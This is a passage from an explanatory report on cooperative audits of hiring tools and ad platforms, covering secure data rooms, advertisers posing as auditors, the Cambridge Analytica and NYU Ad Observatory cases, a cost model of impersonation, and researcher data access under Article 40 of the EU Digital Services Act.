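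A simpler solution is to let auditors see the real records but not take them away. They can work in a secure room on the company's premises or, as the pymetrics auditors did, on a virtual machine. Some companies use a data clean room, an online workspace that opens for a fixed period. When the period ends, the company deletes the data and the auditors' code.

Auditors in a secure environment can examine small groups, trace a strange result back to individual records and change their analysis when they find something unexpected. This matters most for hiring tools. The 2026 study of pymetrics found the worst disparities only by examining jobs one at a time. For a job with 50 Black applicants, adding noise with *ε* at 0.1 would have hidden nearly all of these disparities.

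The drawbacks are mostly practical. Auditors may have to travel, and they take on legal liability because they can see personal data. According to OpenMined, studies done in these environments are also hard to repeat. According to the UK government case study, auditors working on site depend on the company's rules and computing resources. OpenMined promotes a competing method, which may bias its criticism, but the pymetrics auditors also had practical problems, as they had too little computer memory and could not keep their data.

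A contract can deal with most of this. It can specify the computing power, forbid the company to watch the auditors' work and require that a sealed copy of the data be kept for a few years in case somebody disputes the findings. It can also have a third party run the environment. Zaccour and colleagues cite a proposal by British regulators for a "third-party sandbox", where companies would deposit their algorithms for outsiders to analyse.

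Secure environments and noise also work well together. If auditors study the real records inside the secure environment and add noise only to the figures they publish, they can explore the data without using some of the privacy budget on every question. The choice of which figures to publish may still reveal a little about the people in the data, so auditors should decide on the main ones before they look at the records.

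## Advertisers who pose as auditors

Noise and secure rooms protect users from a careless or curious auditor, but a platform also has to check that the auditor is genuine. At the end of their 2021 audit of job ads, Imana and colleagues warned that if platforms offered special access, advertisers "may pretend to be an auditor for their economic or competitive benefit". They also proposed a discount on ads for auditors, but said only that it "risks abuse" too.

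They gave no examples, and there appears to be no public record of an advertiser who got special access by posing as an auditor. This is only weak evidence that the danger is small, because few platforms have offered auditors anything an advertiser would want, and a platform that caught an impostor would have little reason to announce it.

### What an impostor could gain

| Access | What an auditor learns from it | What an advertiser could do with it |
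|---|---|---|
| Delivery statistics by gender, age or race | Whether an ad's viewers differ from its target audience | Find the wording or picture that reaches a particular group |
| Relevance scores | Whether qualified men and women receive similar scores | Test hundreds of versions of an ad for nothing and pay to run only the best |
| Figures on rival campaigns | Whether competing bids, not the algorithm, caused a skew | See which audiences rivals want, and outbid them or avoid them |
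| Cheaper ads | The same as from full-price ads | Run an ordinary campaign at a discount |

Delivery statistics are probably worth the least. In 2021 Facebook gave every advertiser a breakdown by gender, so LinkedIn could presumably have given one to auditors without much harm to its business. The bigger worry is that employers could use the statistics to discriminate. Both platforms limit targeting by age and gender for job ads, but an employer who could see the gender of an ad's viewers might try different pictures until the algorithm showed one mostly to men.

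Relevance scores are more valuable, and they can also reveal information about rivals. LinkedIn's scores depended partly on the predicted performance of the top campaigns competing for the same audience, according to LinkedIn documentation that Imana and colleagues quote. An impostor who requested the same ad's score every day might notice when a strong competitor arrived, even if the platform never released figures on competitors.

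A discount is the easiest benefit to turn into money. If platforms had charged auditors half price, the 2021 audit would have cost about $2,500 less, but a company that passed off a $200,000 advertising campaign as an audit would save $100,000. The platform could not tell the campaign from an audit by looking at the ads, because the auditors' ads were also for real jobs at real companies.

But auditors and advertisers spend differently. The 2021 auditors budgeted only $50 for each ad. A platform could limit the discount to small ads and to the first $10,000 that each auditor spends. This would cover an audit twice as large as the one in 2021, and an impostor could save at most $5,000.

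### Cambridge Analytica

In the nearest precedent, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. The case shows how data collected under a researcher's name can reach a business, although nobody involved claimed to be auditing Facebook.

In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, built a Facebook app that he said was for academic research. Facebook then let apps collect data about their users and also about the users' friends, who might never have heard of the app. Early in 2014, Cambridge Analytica's affiliate SCL Elections approached Kogan and other Cambridge academics. It wanted to predict voters' personalities from the Facebook pages they liked and use the predictions in US election campaigns. The other academics turned down the terms but Kogan went ahead, according to *Investigation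 into data analytics for political purposes update*, a report by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office.

In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps a year to adapt. Kogan's app kept the old access. At the end of May he set up a company, Global Science Research, which signed a contract with SCL Elections six days later. The new partners changed the app's name and terms, and paid people a few dollars each to take a personality survey on it. SCL Elections and Cambridge Analytica covered all the costs, which came to more than $500,000, according to the FTC's *Complaint* against Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix. (The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.)

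The app collected data on 250,000 to 270,000 American users and 50 to 65 million of their friends. Facebook later estimated that the app had reached up to 87 million people worldwide. In written answers to German committees, Facebook (2018) said this estimate might be too high, partly because it did not know when each person had installed the app, and partly because Kogan might not have passed on everything he collected.

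Several checks could have stopped this:

| Check | How it failed |
|---|---|
| The researcher's identity | Kogan really did work at Cambridge, so a check would have cleared him |
| Users' consent | About half of the survey takers first refused to share their data. The app then promised not to take identifiable information, but took the ID number that leads to a person's profile |
| The app's terms | Facebook's software checked that the app had terms, but nobody at Facebook read them |
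| Facebook's review of the app | Kogan applied for continued access under the new rules, using his university credentials. Facebook refused on 7 May 2014, but left his old access open until May 2015 |
| Proof of deletion | Kogan and SCL Elections certified in writing that they had deleted the data. Facebook accepted this, but copies or models built from the data survived |

Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, described the unread terms and the deletion certificates to a UK parliamentary committee. He also said Facebook had learned of the misuse from The Guardian in December 2015.

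Regulators disagreed slightly about how much Kogan's academic status mattered. According to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), Cambridge Analytica sought him out for access to research data it knew it could not easily get commercially. The FTC put more weight on the age of his app. Any developer with an old app, academic or not, kept the same access to friends' data for that year, and the ICO found that Kogan's app took most of its data during this period. In both explanations, the gap was that Facebook did not review the app again when its purpose and funding changed.

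In a second case, closer to ordinary advertising, the broadcaster CNBC reported in April 2018 that a firm called CubeYou had run personality quizzes "for non-profit academic research" and sold the data to marketers. CubeYou denied wrongdoing. The director of the Cambridge centre that had helped to develop the quizzes said users had agreed to both academic and business uses, according to WHYY's *Facebook suspends another data analytics firm as scandal widens*. Facebook suspended the firm but had not known about the quizzes until CNBC called. *Facebook Suspends 2 More Data Firms as Cambridge Analytica Fallout Spreads* (Morris, 2018) reports that Facebook told journalists it could not detect when a group lied about its identity in this way.

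Facebook had closed the main gap by then, because from May 2015 apps could no longer collect data about their users' friends. Developers who wanted more than basic information also had to explain why they needed it. In 2018 Facebook hid the guest lists of events from outside developers, showed users which apps held their data and offered rewards to people who reported misuse. The restrictions also applied to apps made by honest researchers.

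Facebook paid far more for the affair than Cambridge Analytica, the firm that had used the data. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed. Facebook also agreed to pay $5 billion to settle with the FTC. It agreed to pay another $100 million to the US financial regulator, the SEC, for describing misuse of its data as a hypothetical risk after it had already happened. Cambridge Analytica went out of business in May 2018. The ICO had meant to impose a substantial fine on SCL Elections, but dropped the plan because the money would have come from the company's creditors. The FTC later found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived users and ordered it to delete the data.

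### The NYU Ad Observatory

After penalties like these, a platform has good reason to be strict with researchers, but it can also use privacy as an excuse to shut out critics. Facebook's opponents accused it of this in 2021.

In 2020, researchers at New York University (NYU) released a browser extension called Ad Observer. Volunteers installed it to copy the political ads that Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. The researchers published the ads in a database called the Ad Observatory. This was an outside audit, so the researchers had no special access that Facebook could withdraw.

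In October 2020 Facebook told the two lead researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, to switch off the extension and delete their data by 30 November, as NYU Local's *Facebook Demands Shutdown of NYU Research on Political Ads Targeting* reported. They did not comply, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts and the project's pages. Facebook also disabled the account of a lead engineer on the project, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers' Accounts*.

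Facebook's product management director defended the decision in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021). He wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames and profile links, including those of people who had never installed it or agreed to its use. He also wrote that the researchers had declined Facebook's offer of a larger dataset on how advertisers targeted users before the 2020 election.

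The researchers replied that they had taken care not to collect names, user ID numbers or lists of friends, and that thousands of people had volunteered to install the extension, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*. The digital rights group EFF called Facebook's privacy claims misleading and said the extension had violated only the company's secrecy.

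An independent programmer could probably have settled much of this by reading the extension's code. Instead, Facebook decided the matter itself, although the research was about its own conduct. Its offer of data did not solve the problem, because researchers who use only a platform's records cannot check whether those records are complete. Raji and colleagues describe earlier social scientists who worked with Facebook and received data that was late, incomplete and too poorly explained to use.

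Clark had also written that Facebook acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The FTC had tightened that order as part of the Cambridge Analytica settlement, so Facebook was citing a remedy for one researcher's misconduct as a reason to exclude others. Within days, Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research". He added that he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). By then, Facebook had conceded that the researchers had broken its own privacy terms and not the FTC's order, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*.

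The letter corrected the record but did not restore anyone's account. Levine wrote that it was not the FTC's role to settle individual disputes between Facebook and others.

Other companies have obstructed outsiders. Raji and colleagues mention that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society watchdogs. Experiences like these make some auditors suspicious of any special access. A journalist quoted in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) would rather have an exemption from the US computer crime law than the access that EU rules require platforms to provide.

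### When impersonation pays

A simple model can show which safeguards deter impostors and which mostly burden honest auditors. Its figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an impostor pays *c* to get in, for example in fees, legal advice and the cost of setting up a respectable front. It gains *G* if nobody catches it and loses *L* if somebody does, and *d* is the probability of detection. On average, impersonation pays when

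(1 − *d*)*G* − *dL* − *c* > 0,

which is the same as

*d* < (*G* − *c*) ÷ (*G* + *L*).

With a gain of $50,000, a loss of $200,000 and an entry cost of $5,000, the threshold is 45,000 ÷ 250,000, or 18%. An impostor who expects the platform to catch fewer than 18% of impostors would take the risk.

| Situation | *G* | *L* | *c* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50,000 | $200,000 | $5,000 | 18% |
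| Four times the entry cost | $50,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | 12% |
| Twice the penalty | $50,000 | $400,000 | $5,000 | 10% |
| Half the gain | $25,000 | $200,000 | $5,000 | 9% |
| An impostor with nothing to lose | $50,000 | $0 | $5,000 | 90% |

Large contract penalties don't deter a company with no assets or reputation, because it can close when caught, much as SCL Elections did before the ICO could fine it. A refundable deposit of $20,000 would lower such a company's threshold from 90% to 64%, which is still far too high. Making named people sign the contract and accept personal liability would help more. Kogan and Nix could not escape the FTC by closing their companies, and both had to settle with it as individuals.

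Raising the entry cost is a poor way to keep impostors out. If the probability of detection is only 5%, an impostor can expect to make 0.95 × $50,000 − 0.05 × $200,000, or $37,500, before paying to get in. The platform would have to charge at least that much to remove the profit, which is more than seven times what the 2021 auditors spent on ads. An honest auditor with no commercial use for the data cannot earn the money back. With an entry cost of $20,000, the impostor could still expect a profit of $17,500, but graduate students and small campaign groups would already have given up. The platform would have fewer applicants, and a larger share of them would be impostors. The fee would hardly have deterred Cambridge Analytica, which was willing to spend more than $500,000.

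Higher penalties can deter honest auditors too, because a platform may accuse the wrong person. If an honest auditor faces a 3% chance of a mistaken or malicious accusation that costs $200,000, the expected loss is $6,000, more than the whole advertising budget of the 2021 audit. After the Ad Observatory dispute, an auditor might reasonably put the chance above 3%.

Even weak detection can work. If somebody reviews each auditor's activity every month, and each review has an independent 2% chance of exposing an impostor, the chance of exposure over a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5%, which is above the 18% threshold. The true figure would be lower because the reviews would not be fully independent. An impostor who fools the first reviewer will probably fool the next.

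The model also assumes that a detected impostor loses the whole gain. If the impostor can keep what it learned, as some holders of the Facebook data did, the threshold becomes (*G* − *c*) ÷ *L*, or 22.5%, and the monthly reviews in this example would no longer be enough. A platform should therefore watch an auditor most closely in the first few weeks, before the auditor has taken much of value.

### What each safeguard costs

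Under the model, good measures reduce the gain from posing as an auditor or raise the chance of detection, without costing honest auditors much money. Few measures do this perfectly, and most also cost the company something.

| Safeguard | Burden on an impostor | Burden on an honest auditor | Burden on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and funding checks | It must hide its money or recruit a real researcher | Paperwork, and perhaps the loss of anonymity | Staff to check applications |
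| Limits on use | It risks a lawsuit, if anyone finds out | Small, unless the permitted uses are too narrow | Someone has to enforce them |
| Query logs | Unusual patterns may expose it | The company may see what the auditor is testing | Storage and regular review |
| Delay | Information about auctions goes stale | Findings may come too late to matter | Very little |
| Duty to publish | It must write a credible report, and its rivals can read it | Time, and possibly legal costs | Unwelcome findings become public |
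| Non-compete terms | It cannot sell what it learned | Lost work | Very little |
| Access of little commercial use | It finds little worth taking | Some questions become harder to answer | Engineering work |

**Identity and funding checks** catch the crudest impostors. Facebook's experience suggests that checking auditors' funding is more useful than checking their identity. Kogan used his real identity, but asking who was paying for his survey would have led Facebook to SCL Elections. Auditors should have to declare their funding at the start and report any change, since Kogan signed his commercial contract after he had built the app. Background checks can still miss connections. Facebook hired a co-founder of Kogan's company in November 2015 and, according to Schroepfer, did not learn of the connection until much later.

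Identity checks can also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias, Hounsel and Feamster, 2021) tested whether Facebook and Google wrongly blocked harmless ads under their election advertising rules. Seven testers placed 477 ads for music albums, national parks, Veterans Day parades and the like. Google blocked none, and Facebook blocked 10 of 238. The team had planned for testers to go through the platforms' identity checks, but dropped this plan after realising that the platforms would then name the testers in public reports. A platform can avoid this problem by letting a university or another third party check testers' identities and keep them confidential.

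Limits on use did not help Facebook in 2014. Its policy already barred developers from using people's data commercially, but Facebook relied on them to obey. A written limit mainly gives the company grounds to act once it has detected misuse by other means.

Query logs are one way to detect advertisers who pose as auditors. An auditor testing for discrimination usually compares groups, whereas an advertiser tries many versions of one ad and keeps the best. A reviewer can often see the difference in the logs. To keep the tests secret from the company, a third party can hold the logs and report only suspicious activity.

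Companies can delay the release of data so that it is less useful to advertisers. Last year's auction results are of little use to an advertiser but still good enough for a study of long-term discrimination. However, they are useless to an auditor who wants to expose misleading ads before an election. The company also gives up almost nothing by delaying data, which is a reason to distrust this safeguard. A contract could delay figures on rivals' campaigns by several months and give the auditor immediate access to the results of the audit's own ads.

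**A duty to publish** takes away much of an impostor's advantage, because competitors get the same information. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) explains that the EU already requires its vetted researchers to publish their results free of charge and to be independent of commercial interests. The duty suits academics, who want to publish anyway. It should cover only the methods and main results, because publishing every figure the auditor saw would reveal the company's trade secrets. The duty also makes it safer for platforms to offer discounts, since they can charge the full price and refund part of it once the auditor has published a report on those ads. A neutral fund could lend the money to auditors who can't afford to wait.

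**Non-compete terms** protected pymetrics from rivals and put little burden on a tenured professor, but they would ruin an auditing firm that works for several platforms. They also wouldn't stop the likely impostor here, who is an advertiser rather than another platform. The platform would get more protection from a narrower promise that, for a year after the audit, the auditor will not buy ordinary ads on it or advise anyone who does. Casper and colleagues note that employees of AI companies may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers. A company that lets its engineers leave for a rival has a weak case for forbidding auditors to work for one.

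**Access of little commercial use** is the most promising approach because it reduces what every impostor can gain, even one who has no assets and can't be detected. An advertiser wants to know which ad scores highest, while an auditor testing for bias mainly wants to know whether one group scores higher than another. Suppose the first version of an ad gets an average relevance score of 40 among men and 38 among women, and the second gets 70 and 68. If the platform returns only the gap between the groups, the result is two points for both versions. An auditor can then see that men and women received similar scores, but an advertiser can't see that the second version scores far higher.

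The auditor also loses some information by seeing only the gap between scores, because a gap of two points matters much more if the scores are 4 and 2 than if both are high. The platform could also tell the auditor whether both scores are above some minimum. An employer who wants to steer an ad towards men could still use the gaps, so the platform should also limit how many versions of an ad each auditor can test. The privacy budget that protects users already limits this to some extent.

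Each of these safeguards will sometimes flag an honest auditor. Suppose 5 of every 100 applicants are impostors, and screening flags 80% of the impostors and 10% of the honest auditors. It will flag 4 impostors and 9 or 10 honest auditors, so about 70% of the people it flags will be honest. Flagged applicants should therefore be questioned rather than automatically excluded.

The contract should therefore say what happens when the company suspects an auditor. The company may need to suspend access at once to stop a leak, but the suspension should end after a week or two unless the company has put its evidence in writing. Someone both sides chose before the audit should then rule on that evidence. The auditor should keep the right to publish what the audit has already found until that person rules against the auditor.

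## Letting a regulator decide who gets access

When Facebook disabled the NYU researchers' accounts, it was judging the people investigating it. The European Union has since taken part of that power away from the largest platforms. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a public authority decides which researchers may see a platform's non-public data, and the platform must then provide it. The company still knows about the research and supports it with special access, as in a voluntary cooperative audit, but it does not choose the researchers.

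Article 40 applies only to the very large platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated, of which there are about 25. They include Facebook and LinkedIn, the two platforms in the job ad audit, but not hiring tools like the one pymetrics sold. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

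### Public and non-public data

Researchers apply to the company itself, under Article 40(12), for data already visible on the platform, such as public posts and their like counts. For everything else, they apply to a regulator under Article 40(4) to become vetted researchers. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants to check first whether public data would be enough, and says in its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that it cannot request public data for them.

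*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the detailed rules for the non-public route. Its examples of what vetted researchers can request include what individual users saw and clicked, the data behind personalised recommendations, the results of a platform's experiments on its users, and advertising prices. For the software firm's job ad, this could include records of who saw it and why.

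Access granted by a regulator probably would not include running a new test. A platform can object that it does not have the data. If an auditor invents an ad, for example, its relevance scores for the auditor's own volunteers do not exist until the platform calculates them. Researchers also have no right to an explanation of the algorithm, which only regulators can demand, according to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. Terzis and colleagues add that it is unclear how far researchers' access extends to a platform's infrastructure.

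The law does not define "data", so its meaning is open to dispute. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering ready-made, anonymised totals, which are of little use to researchers who want to study particular posts or conversations closely.

### From application to data

The procedure for non-public data has five steps:

1. **Application.** The researcher applies through an online portal to the regulator of the country where the platform has its EU base. The researcher's own national regulator can make a first assessment, but the platform's home regulator decides. This is usually Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of 25 designated services at the time of Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).
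2. **Decision.** The regulator has 80 working days to refuse, with reasons, or to send the platform a formal request that sets the dates and form of access. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
3. **Objection.** The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds: it does not have the data, or access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.
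4. **Mediation.** If the platform still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which must start within 20 working days and last no more than 40. The platform pays. The regulator can decline to take part, and its decision stands if the talks fail. Either side can go to court at any time.
5. **Access.** The platform provides the data along with the documents needed to understand it. It cannot add its own rules on storage or deletion, or restrict standard analysis software in ways that hinder the research, unless the regulator's request allows this.

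If every step takes the full time allowed and the regulator does not extend its own deadline, the platform can keep objecting until about 33 weeks after the application. That is too slow for a study of an election campaign, unless the researchers apply long before the campaign starts.

The procedure also protects independence by limiting what the platform knows about the research and its control over access. The formal request to the platform must state the research topic and the data the researchers want, but it need not include their planned analysis, and it names the researchers only if access requires it. The platform therefore learns less about the tests than pymetrics did from its auditors' work plan. If the platform suspects misuse, it cannot end access itself. Only the regulator can do that, after an investigation and after hearing the researcher's reply.

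Some of this protection disappears if the researchers must work in a secure online environment run by the platform. The operator must keep logs of who used it, and the platform might learn from these what the researchers are testing. The delegated act also allows a third party to run the environment, and researchers should ask for this in their application. Whoever runs it must provide enough computing power, which the pymetrics auditors did not always have.

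### Would the conditions stop an advertiser?

An applicant for non-public data has to meet every condition below.

| Condition | Effect on a disguised advertiser | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | It has to recruit a real academic | Journalists, freelance researchers, and campaign groups whose main work is not research |
| Independence from commercial interests | It has to lie to a regulator | Honest auditing firms |
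| Disclosed funding | It has to hide where the money comes from | Researchers whose donors want to stay anonymous |
| Data security | Very little, because it can pay for good security | Small groups without lawyers or security staff |
| Data that is necessary and proportionate | It has to explain why its study needs, for example, advertising prices | Researchers who are exploring a problem and do not yet know which data matters |
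| A study of "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to fundamental rights | It has to design a believable study | Researchers with other questions, or who study other parts of the world |
| Free publication of results | Competitors can read the findings, but only after the study is over | Almost nobody |

Aleksandr Kogan, who collected the Facebook data for Cambridge Analytica, would have met the first condition because he worked at a university. The second would hardly have stopped him either, since the delegated act suggests a signed declaration as proof of independence. The funding disclosure requirement is stricter, because applicants have to name each funder and give the amount, nature and duration of its support.

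But an honest funding disclosure at the start would not have revealed Kogan's commercial partner, because he found that partner only later. Neither Article 40 nor the delegated act expressly requires researchers to report new funders. A regulator can end access when a researcher stops meeting the conditions, but it has to find out first. It could require researchers to report new funding promptly as a condition of each approval.

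A secure environment would have done more to stop Kogan than any of the seven conditions. He could still have analysed the data under false pretences, but could not easily have passed on the records of millions of people.

The necessity condition is the best safeguard against an advertiser who stays within the rules on affiliation and funding. The delegated act lets researchers request prices and targeting data, both of which are useful to advertisers. An official can remove most of the prices' commercial value by asking why the study needs this month's when last year's would do. This takes some knowledge of advertising, and the delegated act lets regulators consult independent experts.

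**Researchers outside the EU** are eligible in principle, but they have to study risks within the EU. Sending them personal data requires an extra legal safeguard, which can delay the decision. They also have no national regulator to make the first assessment, a problem some researchers inside the EU have had too. The Czech regulator, CTU, states on its *Vetted researcher* page that it is "currently unable to process requests" for vetted status, so Czech researchers have to apply directly to the platform's home regulator.

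Journalists and small campaign groups can usually use only the public route, which doesn't require them to have an affiliation or publish their results free of charge. They still have to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and justify their need for it. Dropping the affiliation requirement is sensible because public data is less sensitive. But the public route also drops the duty to publish, one of the few conditions that reduce what impostors can gain. A platform could let unaffiliated applicants choose between promising to publish and answering more questions about their purpose.

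### No approvals after ten months

The delegated act entered into force on 29 October 2025, according to the Bulgarian regulator CRC's page *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications. Most were for data from social media platforms, on topics such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

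Regulators had still approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which summarises a talk on 16 September by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants. This route therefore could not have produced any findings either. By the time of the talk, 80 working days had passed since the Commission's count in May, so each of the 49 applicants should have received a refusal or a notice of delay, unless they had withdrawn or were still revising the application.

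Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe the rejection of their own request and what other applicants can learn from it. The law firm Matheson, which advises clients on the process, wrote in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet used its power to request data for a researcher.

Weller's talk suggests some reasons for the delay. Regulators send applications back for several rounds of changes. Researchers need a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment, and security that meets international standards. They have to apply separately for each platform they want to compare, and describe data they have never seen. Platforms must publish data catalogues to help, but Weller found them superficial. The delegated act does not limit researchers to the data listed in the catalogues, but thin catalogues still make applications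 harder to write.

Some of these delays are normal for a new procedure. But regulators also have a reason to be too careful, since the public would blame them for a leak of personal data and would never hear about a useful study they had prevented. Publishing how long each application has waited, and why, would put some pressure on regulators to avoid unnecessary delays.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

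National regulators decide on applications, but the Commission enforces the platforms' duty to provide the data. It can investigate, issue preliminary findings and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments to change.

With no approved requests to enforce, the Commission's cases on researcher access have so far concerned public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which was obstructing researchers. The decision settled several disputes about the public route, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*:

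- Charging for access can unlawfully restrict research, especially if researchers have no dedicated alternative.
- A platform cannot reject people only because they do not belong to an institution.
- It cannot reject them for being outside the EU, as X had done on what it called data protection grounds.

In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct its breaches, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The plan covers researchers' access to data, as StartupCafe's *UE aprobă planul de măsuri al platformei X* (2026) reports. Whether researchers get better data will depend on how X carries it out.

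In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data, and that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. These findings are not final, and the companies can contest them. The Commission has also accepted commitments from Meta, but *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* describes them as changes to how users report illegal content and file complaints. AliExpress has made commitments on access to public data.

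Researchers may not be able to enforce the Act themselves, because according to Peers, the case law has not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking it. In Ireland, the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), which includes later amendments, requires a platform to provide the data once the Irish regulator has issued a request. The regulator must also give the researcher a copy of the request, so the researcher can check whether the platform provided everything it was told to.

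### The platforms' own research schemes

Before Article 40, most researchers depended on tools that companies offered voluntarily. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its popular tool CrowdTangle the next year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, and TikTok has its own research interface. Both started in 2023 and provide public data, so the companies also use them as their response to Article 40(12).

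| | Meta Content Library | TikTok's research interface | Vetted access under Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers at universities and other non-profit organisations | University researchers in the US and Europe, and European non-profit researchers | Researchers at research organisations, wherever they are based |
| Who decides | A university data archive, under a scheme that Meta designed | TikTok | A regulator |
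| What it offers | Public posts, mainly for analysis in a secure environment | Public videos, comments and account details | Non-public data |
| Who can withdraw access | Meta | TikTok | The regulator, after hearing the researcher |

The terms of access matter as much as who is eligible. TikTok's original terms required researchers to refresh their data every 15 days and delete anything that had since disappeared from the platform, so a researcher studying how TikTok removes harmful videos would have had to delete the data on the removed videos. The terms also required researchers to send TikTok their papers before publication. Under the delegated act, a platform cannot impose such refresh and deletion rules on vetted researchers unless the regulator has included those rules in its request.

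According to Bruns, X has rejected about three quarters of applications for public data, whereas TikTok has approved about three quarters. These figures do not prove that TikTok is more open, because the companies received different applications and some application forms ask for much more than Article 40 requires. A demanding form can discourage people from applying, and the figures don't count those people. Approval rates also don't measure the quality of the data, which was part of the Commission's complaint about TikTok.

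Article 40(12) makes it harder for a company to close its scheme in Europe, because the company would then have to provide public data in some other way. The Act gives no such protection to a researcher who wants to study the same platform's effects in Brazil or the United States.

### Should access be a legal right?

The strongest reason for a legal right of access is that it also covers companies that would refuse an audit. A company can also end voluntary access just when it becomes embarrassing. Boutopoulou, who works on policy for a British taskforce on data access, gives the example of a legal settlement Meta agreed to in August 2026. The settlement, which still needed a court's approval, included new protections for American teenagers, such as default time limits. Meta's own figures would be weak evidence that the protections work, and outsiders cannot check them without data.

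Platforms object on three main grounds. The first is privacy, and Cambridge Analytica shows that the risk is real. Weller replies, in Bruns's summary, that the same companies regularly sell their data to paying customers. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not answer the objection, because vetted researchers can request individuals' viewing histories, which are more revealing than the totals an advertiser normally gets. Those individuals have not agreed to the research, because under the delegated act, researchers are expected to rely on the public interest or a legitimate interest as their legal basis, not on consent. A better reply is that the regulator can require a secure environment and limit the data to what the study needs, although these safeguards protect users only if someone checks on the researchers after approval.

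The delegated act treats **trade secrets** as a reason to change how researchers see the data, and commercial concerns do not automatically justify a refusal. The law also makes the duty to publish subject to the rights of users, with no similar exception for the platform, and gives the platform no general right to review a paper first. However, a regulator can include a non-disclosure agreement in the terms of access, so researchers should read it before they accept the data. A platform may also manage to withhold data by proposing a less useful substitute, since outsiders will find it hard to judge what they are losing.

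The burden on companies amounts to 49 applications in nearly seven months, or about two for each designated service, though social media platforms received more than their share. Companies also have to maintain catalogues and prepare the data, which could become expensive if approvals increase. So far, researchers have put a great deal of work into the procedure and received no data. The main limit may turn out to be the burden on regulators, since most applications go to one authority in Ireland.

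Companies that the Act does not cover can copy the better parts of the procedure into a voluntary contract. The contract could replace the regulator with an outside arbitrator, set fixed deadlines, and limit the company to a short list of objections. It would require the company to propose an alternative whenever it objected, pay for any mediation, and let the arbitrator decide whether to end access. A small company and its auditors could also agree on deadlines much shorter than 80 working days, because an arbitrator with only one case would need less time to review it.

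## Checking that the auditor sees the real system

A regulator or an arbitrator can make a company hand over data, but someone still has to check that the data is complete and comes from the system ordinary users deal with. In a cooperative audit, the company knows who the auditors are and often prepares their data itself. It may make mistakes in the data, change the system partway through the audit for its own reasons, or behave better than usual while the auditors are watching.

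Facebook's two largest projects with academics ran into trouble, one because of a mistake and the other because of emergency changes to the system. Nobody has shown that the company meant to deceive the researchers in either case, but an auditor may not be able to tell an honest error from a deliberate one.

### Social Science One and the missing half of Facebook

In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook agreed to give academics data on the web links its users shared. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One to decide which researchers would get it. Charities put up $11 million for the research, according to Stanford Law School's *Researchers Finally Get Access To Data On Facebook’s Role In Political Discourse*. Facebook had no say in the choice of researchers and no right to approve their papers.

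King and Persily expected to have Facebook's data in about two months, they recall in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*. It took twenty months, mostly because of negotiations over privacy. The dataset covered 38 million links that people had shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019, and counted how many people had viewed, shared or reacted to each one. It broke these counts down by month, country, age and gender, and in the US also by the political pages people followed, according to Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues (2020), in *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set*. Facebook added noise to the figures to make them differentially private.

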